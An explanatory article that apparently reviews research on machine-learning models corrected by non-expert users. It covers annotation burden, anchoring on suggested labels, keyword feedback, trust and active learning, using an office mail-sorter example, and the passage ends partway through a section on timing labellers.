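# Models maintained by their users: labelling burden, feedback quality and drift when non-experts supply the corrections

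## What it means for users to maintain a model

Many machine-learning systems keep learning from their users after release. A mail program tracks which folder each message ends up in. A chatbot's makers collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and train the next version on them. Most of these users are non-expert users, or lay users, who use the system for its purpose and have no training in machine learning or annotation, though they may know the subject matter very well. In effect they maintain the model, usually while doing something else and sometimes without knowing it. Researchers have studied parts of this arrangement since the early 2000s as interactive machine learning. Engineers more often speak of a "human in the loop".

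### The loop

In an imaginary office, 20 staff share one inbox. Each day 1,000 messages arrive, and a program files each one in one of five folders: Orders, Invoices, Complaints, Job Applications or Other. It gets 90% right, so 100 a day land in the wrong folder.

The program is a classifier, a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, whose names are called labels. Classifiers are usually built by supervised learning, which *Design Patterns for Machine Learning Based Systems with Human-in-the-Loop* (Andersen and Maalej, 2023) describes as learning patterns from labelled examples to make predictions about new ones. For the office, this means that someone gathers old messages with their correct folders, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model until its output matches those folders as often as possible. Training then stops, and the numbers stay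 fixed. Retraining means running the procedure again with newer examples added, perhaps every night or whenever enough have accumulated.

Once the sorter is in use, its predictions and the staff's corrections form a loop. The model puts a message in Invoices. A member of staff opens it, sees that it is a complaint, and drags it to the right folder. The system stores the message with its new folder, and a later training run uses the pair. The changed model sorts the next day's mail, and staff react to its new mistakes.

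Dragging the message corrects one output but doesn't change the model. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026), a review of how people correct computer-drawn outlines in images, makes the same distinction, noting that a user's extra prompts can improve the outline on the screen without changing the model's parameters. A system can therefore collect corrections for months without improving if nobody trains the model on them.

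Feedback is anything a user does that the system treats as evidence about the right output, such as a label, a correction, a rating, an edit or a remark. In a correction, the user replaces the model's output with the one they think is right. Users give much of their feedback without being asked. For example, someone who rephrases a request to a chatbot was probably dissatisfied with the first reply. Evidence inferred from ordinary behaviour in this way is called implicit feedback. Often users don't react at all, which may mean that they agreed, had no time or never looked.

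In *Civil Society in the Loop*, Pustet, Steffen and colleagues (2025) describe a complete feedback loop for a tool they are building with organisations that monitor anti-democratic movements on the messaging service Telegram. Each post appears in a feed with a yes-or-no label for conspiracy theories and a confidence score. Staff react to the labels during their normal monitoring, and the system stores each reaction with the original classification. These reactions are used to refine the model and to test new versions before release. The paper presents a design and a prototype, not a finished deployment, and it acknowledges that people tend to respond when they disagree with a label but not when they agree. Pustet and colleagues consider two remedies. Asking users to rate a full sample of posts would capture agreement but add work outside their normal routine. Treating posts that users saw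 and left alone as approved would add no work for them, but the system would have to track who had seen what, which raises technical and privacy problems.

Nobody can estimate the model's overall error rate from corrections either, because they cover only the outputs that users happened to look at and object to. The 90% for the office sorter has to come from an audit set, which is a random sample of messages that someone labels carefully and that the system never uses for training.

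### Who supplies the labels

Machine-learning practitioners label data while they build or debug a model. They know how labels affect training, for instance that a hundred nearly identical examples add little, but they often know much less about the subject of the data.

Paid annotators label as a job, sometimes by the hour or by the piece on a crowdsourcing site, so they have set time aside for the work. An employer can give them written guidelines that settle borderline cases, such as whether a complaint about an invoice goes under Complaints, and can compare their answers with one another. But annotators do not know the circumstances behind what they label. An annotator reading the office's mail does not know, for example, that the writer phoned yesterday and has already had her refund.

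Much machine-learning theory assumes an annotator like this one. In active learning, the model chooses which examples to have labelled, and the theory treats whoever labels them as an "oracle" that supplies labels on demand. Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues point out in *Power to the People* that active learning's successes came in applications such as text classification, where the oracles are often paid to label over a long period.

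Lay users lack labelling guidelines and time, and they seldom know how their labels affect the model. In *Grounding Interactive Machine Learning Tool Design in How Non-Experts Actually Build Models*, Yang, Suh and colleagues (2018) interviewed 14 people without formal training who were building models for their own purposes, along with 10 professional consultants, and surveyed another 98 non-experts. Almost all the non-experts judged success only by percentage accuracy. When a model did badly, the only remedy most of them had was to add more data. None of them mentioned overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples closely but fails on new ones.

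Both habits would do harm in the office. Even when overall accuracy is 90%, most of the mail in a small folder can be wrong, and more corrections help only if they are right and cover the kind of mail that arrives. But Yang's participants had chosen to build a model, and a majority were trained software engineers, so the ordinary user of a mail program probably knows less about machine learning than they did.

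All the non-experts had a deep understanding of what a prediction was for, and most were also experts in the field the data came from. Consultants needed help with the subject matter, and even the non-experts who hired them took the lead in interpreting the data and blocking manipulations that made no sense. One participant had trained a recogniser for household noises, such as the ding of a microwave, that worked only in his own home, which was the only place he needed it.

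The office's staff have local knowledge of the same kind, and they see the mail as it changes. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, give as one reason for involving end users that they may notice when an initially accurate model becomes less accurate. Their own experiments suggest that users can misjudge such trends, even when they judge individual messages correctly. Participants who reviewed the output of a simulated object detector thought it was getting worse in every condition, although its accuracy never changed. In two further experiments, participants thought a text classifier was getting better, although its accuracy was also constant.

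Not every user is right about every message. An accounts clerk will rarely mislabel an invoice but may guess when labelling a job application. A user's reliability is the probability that their feedback is right, and it can vary by category and over time.

### From slow rounds to constant updates

Traditionally, a lay person influences a model through a practitioner. Amershi and colleagues describe practitioners who were helping biochemists build a taxonomy of proteins. The practitioners clustered the protein structures and took the result to a meeting, where the biochemists objected that two proteins did not belong together or that a cluster was too small. The practitioners then adjusted the parameters and recomputed the clustering for the next meeting. This frustrated the practitioners enough that they developed new algorithms that let a person inspect many clusterings in one sitting.

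Some office software in the 1990s already learned directly from its users. *Experience With a Learning Personal Assistant* (Mitchell, Caruana and colleagues, 1994) describes a calendar assistant that did this, and *MailCat* (Segal and Kephart, 1999) describes a mail-filing assistant built at IBM. MailCat first read the user's existing folders, then put three buttons above each new message for the folders it rated most likely. When the user filed a message, by button or by hand, MailCat promptly updated its classifier using only that message, and its predictions were the same as if it had retrained from scratch on the whole mailbox. In a simulation on the mailboxes of six real users, the top suggestion was right for 60% to 81% of messages, and one of the three suggestions was right for 80% to 98%.

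Users gave feedback by filing, so they didn't have to answer any questions. Their filing habits also changed. *Incremental Learning in SwiftFile*, Segal and Kephart's paper on a later program of the same design, reports that people frequently created, deleted and rearranged folders. The design has lasted, and HCL's *Using SwiftFile*, a help page for the business mail program HCL Notes, describes the same three buttons.

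*Interactive machine learning* (Fails and Olsen, 2003) introduced the term to human-computer interaction research. It described Crayons, a tool that let people with no background in machine learning train a pixel classifier. The user painted over part of an image to mark it as foreground or background, the program showed how it now classified the whole image, and the user painted again where it was wrong. Amershi and colleagues (2014) identified three properties that distinguish this way of working from traditional machine learning. Updates are rapid (the model changes immediately after the user's input), focused (only one aspect of the model changes) and incremental (no single update changes it drastically). Users can therefore steer the model by trial and error without understanding the algorithm.

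*A Review of User Interface Design for Interactive Machine Learning* (Dudley and Kristensson, 2018) defines interactive machine learning as a process in which one or more users build and refine a model through repeated cycles of input and review. It divides such a system into the user, the model, the data and the interface, and describes the user as a potentially unreliable part. One person's idea of a category can shift, different people may disagree about it, and users who do not see their own mistakes blame the system for the resulting poor model. Users can also change their goals to suit what the model can do, as Amershi and colleagues report of some students working with Wekinator, a tool for turning gestures into music.

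Most of this research concerns people who deliberately teach a model. Amershi and colleagues explicitly exclude systems that adapt to people's clicks without their knowledge, and Dudley and Kristensson largely set aside recommender systems because refining the model receives little attention in them. The research findings therefore apply only partly to the office, where staff want the mail answered and a better mail sorter is at most a side benefit.

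With chatbots, far more people began to do this casual kind of maintenance. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, cites systems that drew new training examples from their own conversations after deployment. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the signals the company uses to train its models. Developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how people will rate an output, and then use its predictions to train the chatbot.

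### Burden, quality and drift

The annotation burden is the time and attention that giving feedback takes, and the annoyance it causes. In the office it falls on people who aren't paid to sort mail. Amershi and colleagues, drawing on research into why people write spreadsheets and macros, expect users to put effort into a model only while the benefit seems to them worth the effort. A shared system makes the effort less worthwhile for each user, because the clerk who moves a message spends her own time but all 20 staff share the gain. As the burden grows, the response rate, which is the share of opportunities for feedback that users take, will tend to fall.

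The answers that users do give may get worse. Amershi and colleagues report an experiment by Cakmak and others in which participants taught a robot by example while it constantly asked them questions. They found the constant questions annoying, and some said that they had begun to "turn their brain off" or had lost track of what they were teaching. Wrong answers given in that state add label noise, meaning wrong labels in the training data, whether random or following a pattern. Noise with a pattern is usually more harmful because random mistakes partly cancel out. If everyone in the office files refund requests under the wrong heading, the training procedure cannot distinguish that habit from a fact about the mail.

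Drift is a change over time in the incoming data, in what users mean by a label, or in how they give feedback. For example, a new supplier may send invoices in an unfamiliar layout, the manager may decide that refund requests now belong under Complaints, or the staff may stop correcting the Other folder.

These problems make one another worse. Drift in the mail causes new errors, which require more corrections. As the burden on staff grows, they answer less often and less carefully, so the model trains on fewer and worse labels. It then misfiles more mail, which adds to the corrections needed.

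That circle is an inference from separate studies of its parts, and the evidence for the parts is uneven. Kongsilp's simulations support the step from bad training examples to a bad model. A small language model trained every night on whichever of its own attempts a judge had accepted, and it tended to end up worse when a larger share of those attempts were failures. In Honeycutt and colleagues' object-detection experiment, people who had to adjust the detector's boxes trusted it less, and thought it less accurate, than people who only marked its answers right or wrong. No such loss appeared with the text classifier, where participants adjusted a list of relevant words and the right list was partly a matter of opinion. Most office mail clearly belongs in one folder, so the staff's corrections are probably more like adjusting the boxes than adjusting the word lists.

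The cycle can also work in the users' favour, because a sorter that improves makes fewer errors and leaves the staff less to correct. But if the number of corrections halves over a few months, the sorter may have improved, or the staff may have given up on it, or they may trust it so much that they no longer check it. A fresh audit set would show whether the error rate had fallen.

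## Designing the request and the correction screen

The office sorter can learn only from the feedback its screen lets staff give. If they can only drag a message to another folder, they supply only a label. Designers could instead ask them to confirm a folder, compare two messages, rewrite a draft reply or point out the words that misled the model. These requests differ in the work they make for staff, the information they give the training procedure and the mistakes they encourage.

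### Five ways to ask

The most familiar request is to choose a label from a list. With five folders, a clerk needs a few seconds to read and one click to answer. Longer lists take more time because she has to know where each category ends and the next begins. The training procedure gets a complete answer, since choosing one folder rules out the other four. But she has to pick one folder even when a message contains both an order and a complaint, and the stored label doesn't record that she hesitated. If she is in a hurry, she may put difficult messages in Other.

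Confirming a suggested folder takes less work than choosing one from the list, because the clerk reads only the message and one folder name before clicking yes or no. A considered yes is as useful as a label chosen from the list, but a no leaves four possible folders. If the screen doesn't then ask for the correct folder, the sorter's 100 daily errors yield at most 100 messages marked as misfiled, with no record of where they belong. Clerks are also likely to click yes by mistake when they have barely looked at the message.

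In a comparison, the user chooses which of two items is better or more urgent. Comparisons suit matters of degree, because two clerks may agree on which complaint should come first even if one would call it "urgent" and the other "fairly urgent". However, the user has to read two items for each answer, and ranking eight complaints can take 16 comparisons even with the most efficient method, whereas scoring each one takes eight answers. A comparison also doesn't show whether either item is good enough, since the better of two draft replies may still be unfit to send. When the two items are nearly alike, the answer is close to random, but it enters the training data like any other preference.

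Editing the output usually takes the most effort, whether the user redraws a box around a face or rewrites a draft reply, but it gives the system a finished answer to store. The system can also locate the fault by comparing the two versions, though the comparison doesn't show why the user made the edit. A clerk who changes a sentence may have fixed a wrong refund or only softened the tone. Users also stop editing when the result is good enough for them, and training may then treat everything they left unchanged as correct.

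Finally, users can change the model's features, which are the properties of the input it uses, such as the presence of a particular word, or their weights, which set how much each feature counts. A clerk who removes "regards" from the words that count towards Complaints changes how the model treats every message containing that word, whereas a label would add only one example. A bad choice therefore also affects every message containing the word. Choosing words is also harder than labelling a message, because she has to think of words that are common in one folder and rare in the other four.

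### Suggested labels and the pull towards the model

Many correction screens show the model's answer before the user gives one, as MailCat did with its three folder buttons. This can save a lot of time. In *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation* (2023), people marking up the grammar of sentences took almost 1.7 times as long when they started from scratch as when they corrected a parser's output. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), 18 people divided videos into labelled segments, and 72% of them worked faster with suggestions, with a median gain of 35%. The annotators could submit some suggestions unchanged after looking them over.

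Showing people suggested labels risks anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured both labelling time and anchoring in the same experiment. They recruited 410 crowdworkers to label excerpts from community conversations. The main set contained 200 excerpts from discussions in New York about Covid-19 and vaccination. Five people worked on each excerpt, choosing from 20 possible labels. One group saw no suggestions. Three others saw labels from the language model GPT-4, shown as a plain list, a list that named AI as its source, or options already highlighted in the form.

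Suggestions saved no time. People without them spent an average of 54 seconds on an excerpt, and the groups with suggestions averaged 66 to 79. The groups with suggestions also had to rate how helpful they were, which may account for the extra seconds, so the experiment doesn't show that suggestions slow people down.

The suggestions strongly influenced the annotators. Without them, 40% of the labels that GPT-4 proposed matched the majority view of the five annotators. With them, 81% to 87% did, whether or not AI was named as the source. Unanimous agreement with GPT-4's labels rose from 8% to 38% when the form had them already highlighted. When annotators saw the plain list, the number of excerpts given the label for people who based their vaccination decision on data rose from 4 to 19, enough to change what anyone using the labels would conclude about why people got vaccinated.

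Schroeder and colleagues then scored the same GPT-4 output against both sets of human labels. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels that it finds. GPT-4 averaged 0.47 against labels from people who had worked alone and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions.

Whoever labels an audit set must not see the model's answers. Suppose the office audits 500 messages, of which the sorter has misfiled 50. A labeller who sees the sorter's chosen folders and accepts 15 of the 50 mistakes will report 93% accuracy, when the true figure is 90%.

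One would expect less anchoring with office mail than with the New York excerpts, because most mail has one right folder and the excerpts often had several defensible labels. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) studied a task with checkable answers. The researchers showed 2,784 people ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse-gas figure presented as correct "according to the AI". They had written the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong. Half of the participants could reject a figure with a click, while the other half also had to type in the right one.

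Participants who had to type to disagree rejected fewer figures. They accepted more wrong ones, as expected when disagreeing takes more effort than agreeing, but they also rejected fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, though the difference disappeared once the analysis accounted for participants' characteristics and the time they spent. Both scores are modest, since four of the seven scored figures were wrong and a person who rejected everything would have scored 57%. Because everyone saw suggestions, the experiment cannot show how people would have done without them.

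Whether an office should ask staff to name the right folder depends partly on how accurate the sorter already is. Suppose, with invented rates, that the sorter files 900 of 1,000 messages correctly and staff check them all. With a plain "wrong" button, they miss 30 errors and wrongly reject 45 correct filings, for a total of 75 mistakes. When they must also name the right folder, they miss 40 errors but wrongly reject only 27 correct filings, for a total of 67. If the sorter were right only half the time, the same rates would produce 175 mistakes with the plain button and 215 when staff must name the folder. Asking for the folder also yields a usable label whenever someone disagrees with the sorter, a benefit these totals don't include.

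Beck and colleagues also varied the kind of error. Participants caught 82% of the figures with garbled digits, about 77% of those copied from the wrong row or column, and only 31% of those that broke a definition printed at the bottom of the screen. Office staff would probably likewise notice a job application among the invoices but accept a refund request that a house rule assigns to another folder. People with a favourable view of AI accepted more wrong figures than sceptics did, even in this factual task.

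Other experiments found much less anchoring. In *Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains* (2019), annotators marked steps of reasoning, such as generating a hypothesis or evaluating evidence. Suggestions saved time even though the models were mediocre. Annotators drifted slightly towards the labels the model favoured in one domain and showed no obvious drift in the other, and the paper calls the bias negligible. Annotators may not need expertise to resist anchoring. The non-expert students in *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021) corrected many of the model's errors, including 99 irrelevant tweets that it had labelled as comments. The same paper warns that people may accept more errors as they come to trust a model whose suggestions are consistently good.

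Suggestions probably influence users most when several answers seem plausible and the user has no settled view. This is a problem for a system that trains on users' corrections, because these borderline cases are where it most needs correcting. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which the errors left after people reviewed a model's labels followed a pattern, while the errors of people working alone were more random. If the sorter tends to put refund requests under Invoices and staff let them pass, it will next be trained on its own labels as if staff had chosen them. The office could measure this influence by hiding the suggestion on a small random share of messages and checking whether staff then disagree with the sorter more often.

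### Correcting the words the model relies on

A label shows that a model was wrong about one message. Users often know why it was wrong, and in the 2000s a group at Oregon State University tried to collect those reasons too. In their first study, people understood keyword explanations, and most of their comments were about which words the program should use (53%) or how much the words should count (12%). Turning those comments into strict rules for the classifier either made it worse or hardly changed it.

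For the follow-up, Stumpf, Sullivan and colleagues (2008), in *Integrating Rich User Feedback into Intelligent User Interfaces*, built a mail program that listed the ten most important words behind each predicted folder. Users could add words, delete them or raise their weights with a slider. The program used these words to label further messages for training:

1. For each folder, it collected the words that the user had added or reweighted, each with a weight of up to 2.
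2. For each unlabelled message, it added up the weights of the words that occurred in it, folder by folder.
3. It subtracted the second-highest total from the highest. A large gap meant that the user's words pointed clearly to one folder.
4. It put the ten messages with the largest gaps into the training set, labelled with the winning folder.

An office clerk might give "refund" a weight of 1.5 and "broken" a weight of 1 for Complaints, and "delivery" a weight of 0.8 for Orders. A message containing all three words scores 2.5 for Complaints and 0.8 for Orders. The gap of 1.7 makes the message a strong candidate for the training set as a complaint, even though the clerk never opened it.

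Stumpf and colleagues recruited 43 students without a background in computer science for the experiment. The program started with 50 sorted emails from Enron, the bankrupt energy company whose mail became a public research collection, and the students had 40 minutes to work through 50 more. Some files were corrupted, so usable logs remained for only 30 students. The researchers then tested the resulting classifiers on 1,051 other emails.

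For 60% of the students, a classifier that used both their keywords and their folder choices was more accurate than one that used only their folder choices. Keywords improved accuracy by 45% in the best case and reduced it by 47% in the worst. The results were similar when the comparison was with a classifier trained on the original Enron employees' folders, with a gain for 60% of students, a best case of plus 54% and a worst of minus 46%. A feature that helps most users somewhat but makes the classifier much less accurate for a few would be hard to justify releasing.

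Some of the trouble arose because the students were filing strangers' mail, and they chose the same folder as the original owner only 64% of the time. The classifier was also unstable while it had few examples. For one student, it correctly filed many emails from a folder called Systems after 50 examples but almost none after the 51st, and its accuracy settled only after about 70.

The students could watch this happen because the program marked in red every message whose predicted folder had changed. Twelve of them complained that a small change to one word could move most of the inbox, which the researchers called the "wall of red". Another 16 complained that their feedback had too little effect. They used the undo button for only 1.3% of their keyword changes, mainly when a change had sent many messages to the wrong folder. The red marking was unpleasant, but it evidently helped people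 notice when they had made the sorting worse.

Students who took longer between filings, or who tried more folders and so saw more of the keywords, also ended up with more accurate classifiers. This is a correlation among 30 people, but it suggests that a busy clerk who adds a word in passing would do worse than the students.

Asking users for words can improve a model more than asking for labels when the categories have distinctive vocabularies. Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *No Explainability without Accountability*, asked people to review 20 emails that a model had sorted into hockey and baseball. Some confirmed or corrected each label, while others named the three most useful words in each email. The labels raised a weak model's accuracy from 76.5% to 83.6% on average, and the words raised it to 86.2%. For a model already at 94.4%, the results were 95.1% and 95.8%. The words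 therefore added 2.6 points more than the labels for the weak model and 0.7 for the good one, but each person had to supply 60 words instead of 20 clicks. That extra work looks hard to justify for daily use in an office whose sorter is at 90% and whose complaints often mention invoices and orders. It makes more sense in the first days after someone creates a folder.

### Statistics that lead users to reinforce chance

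A list of the model's most important words also reflects coincidences in the training data. Suppose a word unrelated to the choice of folder occurs in five training messages, each as likely to come from Complaints as from Orders. The chance that all five come from Complaints is one in 32. If the mail contains 1,000 such words, about 31 of them will look like perfect signs of a complaint.

Suppose the correction screen lists the words the model associates with Complaints, and "Thursday" is near the top because of five messages. A clerk sees it there, remembers that the delivery van is often late on Thursdays, and marks the word as important. The training procedure treats her answer as new evidence, but she gave it because those five messages had put the word on the list, so they now count twice.

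Daee and colleagues, in *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction* (2017), call this double use of data and warn that it leads to overfitting. Their remedy is a user model, a mathematical description of how a person arrives at an answer. It assumes that the user reasonably combines what she already knew with what the screen showed her. The system can then infer from her answer what she knew beforehand, and learn only from that.

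In a simplified version that uses only odds, suppose the training data favour the relevance of "Thursday" by 4 to 1 and the screen shows this. A clerk with no opinion of her own would then also answer 4 to 1. A naive system multiplies the two to get 16 to 1. The corrected system first divides her answer by the odds shown on the screen, which leaves 1 to 1, so she has added nothing and the total stays at 4 to 1. If she had answered 12 to 1, her own contribution would have been 3 to 1 and the total 12 to 1.

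Daee and colleagues tested the method with 48 people who judged how relevant words were in a sentiment-analysis task, and it improved the predictions. The method depends on users weighing the evidence roughly as the model assumes. If an experienced clerk ignores the statistics and answers 4 to 1 from her own knowledge, the correction discards that knowledge. A simpler precaution is to ask for her view before showing her the statistics, though she then answers without the help that seeing the model's words may offer.

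### Explanations, requests and trust

The hockey and baseball experiments mainly examined how people feel when they see explanations of a model's predictions. Smith-Renner and colleagues ran one experiment with the weak model and one with the good model. Each had 180 participants, who imagined they were sorting their boss's mail. Half saw the three words that had most influenced each prediction. Within each half, a third gave no feedback, a third confirmed or corrected the model's labels, and a third named useful words. The researchers told those who gave feedback that it would be added to the model after they finished the 20 emails.

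With the weak model, explanations made people more frustrated and less trusting, because the highlighted words showed how poor its reasons were. The chance to give feedback reduced frustration and raised trust, so an explanation with no way to respond was the worst combination. With the good model, frustration was lower throughout, and neither explanations nor feedback changed it. However, people who had to name words without seeing the ones the model had highlighted trusted it less than people who saw no explanation and gave no feedback.

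Explanations did not lead people to give better feedback here. The updated models' accuracy differed by less than 0.2 percentage points between people who had seen explanations and people who had not. Participants may have needed no help telling only two sports apart, and the result might differ for a sorter whose folders overlap.

*Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020) reached the opposite conclusion about the effect of giving feedback. The 153 participants reviewed three rounds of 30 images with boxes supposedly drawn by a face detector. The researchers had placed the boxes by hand, with errors in 18 of the 90 images. Depending on the group, accuracy rose from 70% to 90% over the rounds, fell from 90% to 70%, or stayed at 80%. All participants marked the detection in each image as right or wrong.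 Half also had to delete wrong boxes and draw missing ones, believing that the system would learn from these corrections between rounds.

Correcting the boxes lowered both trust and perceived accuracy, as in the same group's later detector experiment, and here it did so even among people who saw the detector improve. Honeycutt and colleagues suspect that correcting errors made them more memorable, since participants worked on the detector's failures and moved quickly past its successes. The corrections were also more work, and each round ended with a 45-second wait for an update that never took place.

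The two results conflict less than they seem to. Smith-Renner and colleagues asked whether people would trust the model to sort the boss's mail, after promising an update but before anyone had seen its effect. Honeycutt and colleagues asked whether the system performs reliably, after participants had seen three rounds of its mistakes. Hope of improvement could raise trust in the first case without changing the reliability ratings in the second. The amount of work also differed, since correcting a sports label takes one click. The experiments partly agree on perceived accuracy, because people who named words for the weak text model thought it was less accurate than people who gave no feedback did.

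Asking office staff for a quick correction probably does not harm their trust in the sorter, especially if it makes visible mistakes and staff would otherwise have no way to respond. Compulsory and laborious corrections are riskier. They may lead staff to underrate a sorter that is improving, and staff who distrust it have less reason to maintain it. Honeycutt and colleagues tested only compulsory feedback, so the effect of optional requests is still unknown.

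Designers need to manage users' expectations whether or not those users give feedback. In the weak-model experiment, 53% of the participants who had given the model no feedback still expected it to get an email right that it had earlier got wrong. Some believed that such programs improve simply by running. Staff who believe that may see no need to correct anything, and those who do make corrections may give up if the same error returns the next morning. A line on the screen showing when the sorter will next learn from corrections takes almost no effort to add. Among the people who corrected boxes, those who saw accuracy rise were more confident that the detector was using their input properly than those who saw no change.

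### Deciding that a model is good enough

A correction screen also has to help users decide when to stop. The non-experts whom Yang and colleagues interviewed used the accuracy score to decide, and none of them doubted that their models were valid. The consultants they had hired trusted the results less than they did. When more data didn't help, some moved to a more complicated algorithm, but none had ever removed or simplified a feature. One gave up on features after changing them for a week made no difference.

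The consultants, by contrast, started with a simple model and changed one component at a time, so that they could tell which change had caused a problem. After release they watched the incoming data and the model's performance for weeks. A clerk will not do that, and Yang and colleagues propose that the software do part of this work. In their design, test-driven machine teaching, the user first picks examples and gives the right answer for each. The tool warns if the selection is unbalanced, for instance if it contains only messages that belong in the folder and none that look similar but don't belong. After training, it shows how the model handled each example.

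The office might choose a complaint about an invoice, an order with a CV attached by mistake and a dozen other awkward messages. Staff could see at a glance which ones the sorter still gets wrong, which is more useful to them than knowing that accuracy rose from 90% to 91%. Yang and colleagues offer the design as a starting point and did not test it with users. If people keep adjusting a model until it passes their chosen examples, its score on them becomes a poor guide to how it handles other mail, so the office would still need its audit set.

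Picking good examples matters even more when one person trains a recogniser alone. In Yang's study, the participant who built a detector for household noises recorded sound, marked the stretches that contained each event and trained the detector on those. He could play back a recording to hear whether it had caught the microwave or a passing lorry. Deaf people, who stand to gain most from such a detector, can't check their recordings that way. Blind people who teach a phone to tell medicine bottles apart likewise can't look through their photographs for blur or for a bottle half out of the frame.

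A high accuracy score would not reveal these faults. If every photograph of the bottle includes the same kitchen table, the recogniser may have learned the table, in which case it will do well on other photographs taken there but fail in the bathroom. The screen therefore has to describe the examples in a form the user can perceive. A deaf user could see a picture of the sound with the loud parts marked, and a blind user could hear a warning that the object is cut off or that the last ten photographs are nearly identical. The warning is most useful while the user is still holding the camera, because a bad example is easy to replace then and hard to find later.

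### Choices with measured support, and customary ones

Experimental evidence supports showing users a short list of likely labels. *Increasing the Speed and Accuracy of Data Labeling Through an AI Assisted Interface* (2021) tested a screen that recommended a label and narrowed a long list to the most probable ones. Its 54 participants worked faster and more accurately with this help, especially when the narrowed list included the right label. The other labels must still be easy to find. MailCat's three buttons sometimes left out the right folder, and a clerk who can't find it quickly may settle for a wrong one.

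Prompts can also catch errors as people make them. *LabelAId* (2024) describes a crowdsourcing system that gives people advice as they label. It raised precision, the share of their labels that were right, by up to 19% without taking more of their time. About 82% of the participants found the prompts helpful, and about 65% liked them. But a prompt is a model's suggestion and can lead a user to change a correct label, so a screen that uses prompts should record whether the user changed the label before or after seeing one.

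For the office, the experiments support a screen that shows two or three likely folders, keeps the rest one click away, and collects the right folder as part of any correction. The people who label the audit set should use a separate screen with no suggestions. If the screen shows the words behind the sorter's choice, staff should have some way to respond to them. If it prompts staff for words, it should also show the words the sorter used. These last two points rest on one pair of experiments with a very simple task.

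Designers adopt other features, such as an undo button or a confidence score, because they seem sensible. Seven of Stumpf's students asked for a way to make the program unlearn something, and all of them had an undo button, but nobody compared the results with a version that lacked it. Pustet and colleagues show a confidence score beside each label. The score could prompt users to look harder at doubtful cases, or it could lead them to skip the confident ones, some of which will be wrong.

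Beck and colleagues found that a bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference to accuracy. It also did not matter whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong, which gives little support for arranging a user's first cases to make a good impression.

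## Deciding which cases to ask about, and when

The office receives 1,000 messages a day, and nobody will confirm them all, even on a well-designed screen, so the system has to choose a few to ask about. Most research on that choice belongs to active learning, which aims for higher accuracy from fewer labels (Settles, *Active Learning Literature Survey*, 2010).

### Asking about the doubtful cases

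The commonest form of active learning is uncertainty sampling, which asks about whatever the model finds hardest to classify. In the office it would work like this:

1. Someone files a small starting set of messages by hand, and the training procedure builds a first model from them.
2. For every unlabelled message, the model estimates the probability of each of the five folders.
3. The system turns those probabilities into an uncertainty score and picks the message with the highest score.
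4. A member of staff names the right folder.
5. The message joins the training set, the model retrains, and the cycle returns to step 2.

Entropy is a common score for uncertainty. To compute it, the system multiplies each folder's probability by the base-2 logarithm of that probability, adds up the results and reverses the sign. Suppose the model gives one message a 45% chance of belonging in Complaints, 40% in Invoices and 5% in each of the other three folders. Its entropy is 1.70 bits, out of a maximum of 2.32 for five folders. A message with a 96% chance of belonging in Orders and 1% for each other folder has an entropy of 0.32 bits. The system asks about the first message because the answer will help it separate complaints from invoices, whereas the answer for the second would almost certainly be "Orders".

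The entropy score is only as reliable as the model's probabilities. If the sorter gives refund requests a 95% chance of belonging in Invoices, but the house rule puts them in Complaints, their entropy is low and the system never selects them for labelling. *A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models* (Herde, Huseljic and colleagues, 2021) describes a trade-off between refining the model's existing boundaries and exploring unfamiliar regions of the data. Choosing some questions at random is an easy way to explore.

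Another score, expected error reduction, is based more directly on accuracy. It retrains the model with each possible label for each candidate message, then picks the message that leads to the lowest estimated error. With 1,000 candidate messages and five folders, this takes 5,000 training runs to choose one message to ask about.

### What the method assumes about the person answering

The person appears only in step 4. Traditional active learning, as Herde and colleagues describe it, assumes that this person is always available, is always right and needs the same effort to answer any question. Office staff meet none of these assumptions. A clerk may be on the phone, or may not know whether a message counts as a complaint. She can file a one-line order in three seconds but may need two minutes for a long letter with attachments. Uncertainty sampling adds to these problems because it selects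 ambiguous messages, which often take people longer to label and lead them to make more mistakes.

In *Proactive learning*, Donmez and Carbonell (2008) identify four such assumptions about the person, or "oracle": that it never errs, always answers, is the only one, and charges nothing or the same for every answer. Their method drops all four. The system jointly chooses a message and a person to ask about it, aiming for the most benefit within a limited budget.

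Suppose the sorter has 100 doubtful invoices to ask about. The accounts clerk would answer half the questions and get 95% of those right, while the receptionist would answer 90% and get 70% of those right. On average, the clerk would supply 47.5 right labels and 2.5 wrong ones, and the receptionist 63 right and 27 wrong. If each wrong label cancels out a right one, the clerk is the better person to ask, with a net 45 right labels to the receptionist's 36. But if the clerk takes three times as long over each answer, the receptionist supplies more net right labels per hour of staff time.

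Wray and Zilberstein's *A POMDP Formulation of Proactive Learning* extends the method to a sequence of choices. At each step, the system estimates how likely the labels it has already collected are to be correct, and compares the cost of asking someone else with the value of a correct label.

All this requires estimates of how often each person answers and how often those answers are right. An office sorter starts with neither estimate and can get them only by asking. It also has few labels at that stage, and *Active Learning with a Noisy Annotator* (Shafir, Hacohen and Weinshall, 2025) notes that most active-learning methods perform poorly with few labels, and worse when some of them are wrong.

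### Counting minutes instead of labels

Active-learning studies usually simulate the person who labels the data. The experimenters take a data set that people have already labelled, reveal each label when the algorithm selects that example, and assume that every label takes the same effort. Baldridge and Palmer (2009), in *How well does active learning actually work?*, instead timed two people as they labelled morphemes, the smallest meaningful parts of words, in texts in the Mayan language Uspanteko.

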